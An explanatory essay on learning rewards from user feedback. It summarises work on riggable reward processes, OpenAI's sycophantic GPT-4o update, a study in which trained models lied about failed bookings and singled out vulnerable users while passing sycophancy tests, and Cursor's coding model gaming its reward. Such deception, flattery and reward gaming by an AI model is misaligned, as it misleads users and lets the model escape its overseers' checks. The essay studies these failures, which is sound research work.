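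*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 50 percent either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

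In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Armstrong and colleagues simulated this on a small grid. A future banker gets a reward of 10 for money, a future doctor gets a reward of 1 for a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father is nearer, but the researchers counted the mother's answer as the correct one.

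| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, but the agent doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, though the mother may disagree |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows |
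| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money |

In the last case, the agent stays undecided and expects a reward of 4.9 for taking the money. It gets −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed. Going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The unnecessary walk to the mother in the third case lowers the reward by 0.4 whichever career is right.

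The proposed remedy is to base the goal on something the agent can't affect. Suppose the agent has to maximize a reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write one itself, but this achieves nothing if the goal is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. On the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked avoided all these mistakes.

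According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" requires defining both "asking" and "parent". Yudkowsky's objection to rules for learning values applies here too, since people can't correct a mistake in a rule they have made unchangeable. The two properties also don't make the formal target T match people's true values V. An uninfluenceable agent will still follow the mother's judgment if she is wrong about what would suit her child.

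### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

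The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence, since the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then decided to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

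In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it is harder to learn. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions from users, warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict.

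### Models that learn to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what stronger training on users' ratings could do. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained language model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

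When the simulated users rewarded harmful behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and gave lower ratings when told about them.

The researchers then arranged for only 2 percent of users in the conversations about personal problems to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

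Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking.

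The study used simulated users designed to give exploitable ratings, so it shows what training can do with such ratings but not how common they are. Evidence from real products suggests that user feedback can be unreliable there too, though the problems are milder. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting users' heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart when they are refused. In Meta's work on AI characters, Nie and colleagues kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They found only two user signals reliable enough to help select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up.

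*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviors over different time periods. Engineers could then see which behavior an exploit was increasing and penalize it.

Feedback works better when users quickly learn whether the AI did its job. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that the company Cursor updates from users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

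This model also found exploits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. These questions protected its score, which is the same reason Armstrong's agent avoided asking them. The engineers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

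Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when real users have work to finish. That is plausible for code, because a broken program soon frustrates its user, but a user the model flatters may never complain. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is hard to verify.

The same doubt applies to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system. Training it directly on users' reactions increased watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training with a reward model. Using real reactions avoids the reward model's errors, but people don't always benefit from watching more.

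### How a slight preference for agreement grows

It would be easy to conclude from GPT-4o that people simply prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less consistent pattern in three large sets of human judgments. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference (percentage points) |
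|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases in which the user was right. The datasets differed most where agreement would be a mistake. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect of feedback therefore seems to depend heavily on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

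Even a slight preference can have a large effect after optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ × reward). Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time, and judges prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 55 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreement a reward lead of about 0.2. If the answers don't differ in any other way, training has the following effect:

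| Optimization pressure (λ) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

More judgments from the same people would only measure the 55 percent more precisely. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. This can work once designers know about the bias, but it doesn't help them discover other biases.

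Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. Models trained to emphasize 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on opposite instructions. The researchers had chosen values likely to show this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

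Giving a model information about the user can make it agree with them more, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points.

### Is continued learning at fault?

Most of these failures come from treating approval as the target. A reward model trained once, on a fixed set of ratings, would favor agreement for the same reason. Continued feedback also ended the GPT-4o episode. People looked at the model's behavior, decided the ratings had misled them, and restored the earlier version. Cursor's engineers did something similar when they changed their reward. In Yudkowsky's terms, both groups changed the formal target T.

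But continued learning adds a new danger, because the model's behavior helps produce the next round of evidence. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations about risky decisions in which users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the risk. Unlike Armstrong's agent, it didn't need to foresee this effect, because training reinforced whatever had raised the ratings.

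The remedies for these two problems conflict. An uninfluenceable process needs rules that nobody can change while it runs, but OpenAI and Cursor could repair their systems only because they could change the rules. A workable compromise is to keep some human judgments out of the reward and use them only to check the result, as OpenAI now intends to do with its hands-on testers. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for pleasing the testers, although a company that keeps retraining until the testers approve still selects somewhat for their approval.

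Such checks also work only if someone notices the fault. GPT-4o flattered so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that misled only 2 percent of its users could pass the same checks, and those users might be the least likely to complain.
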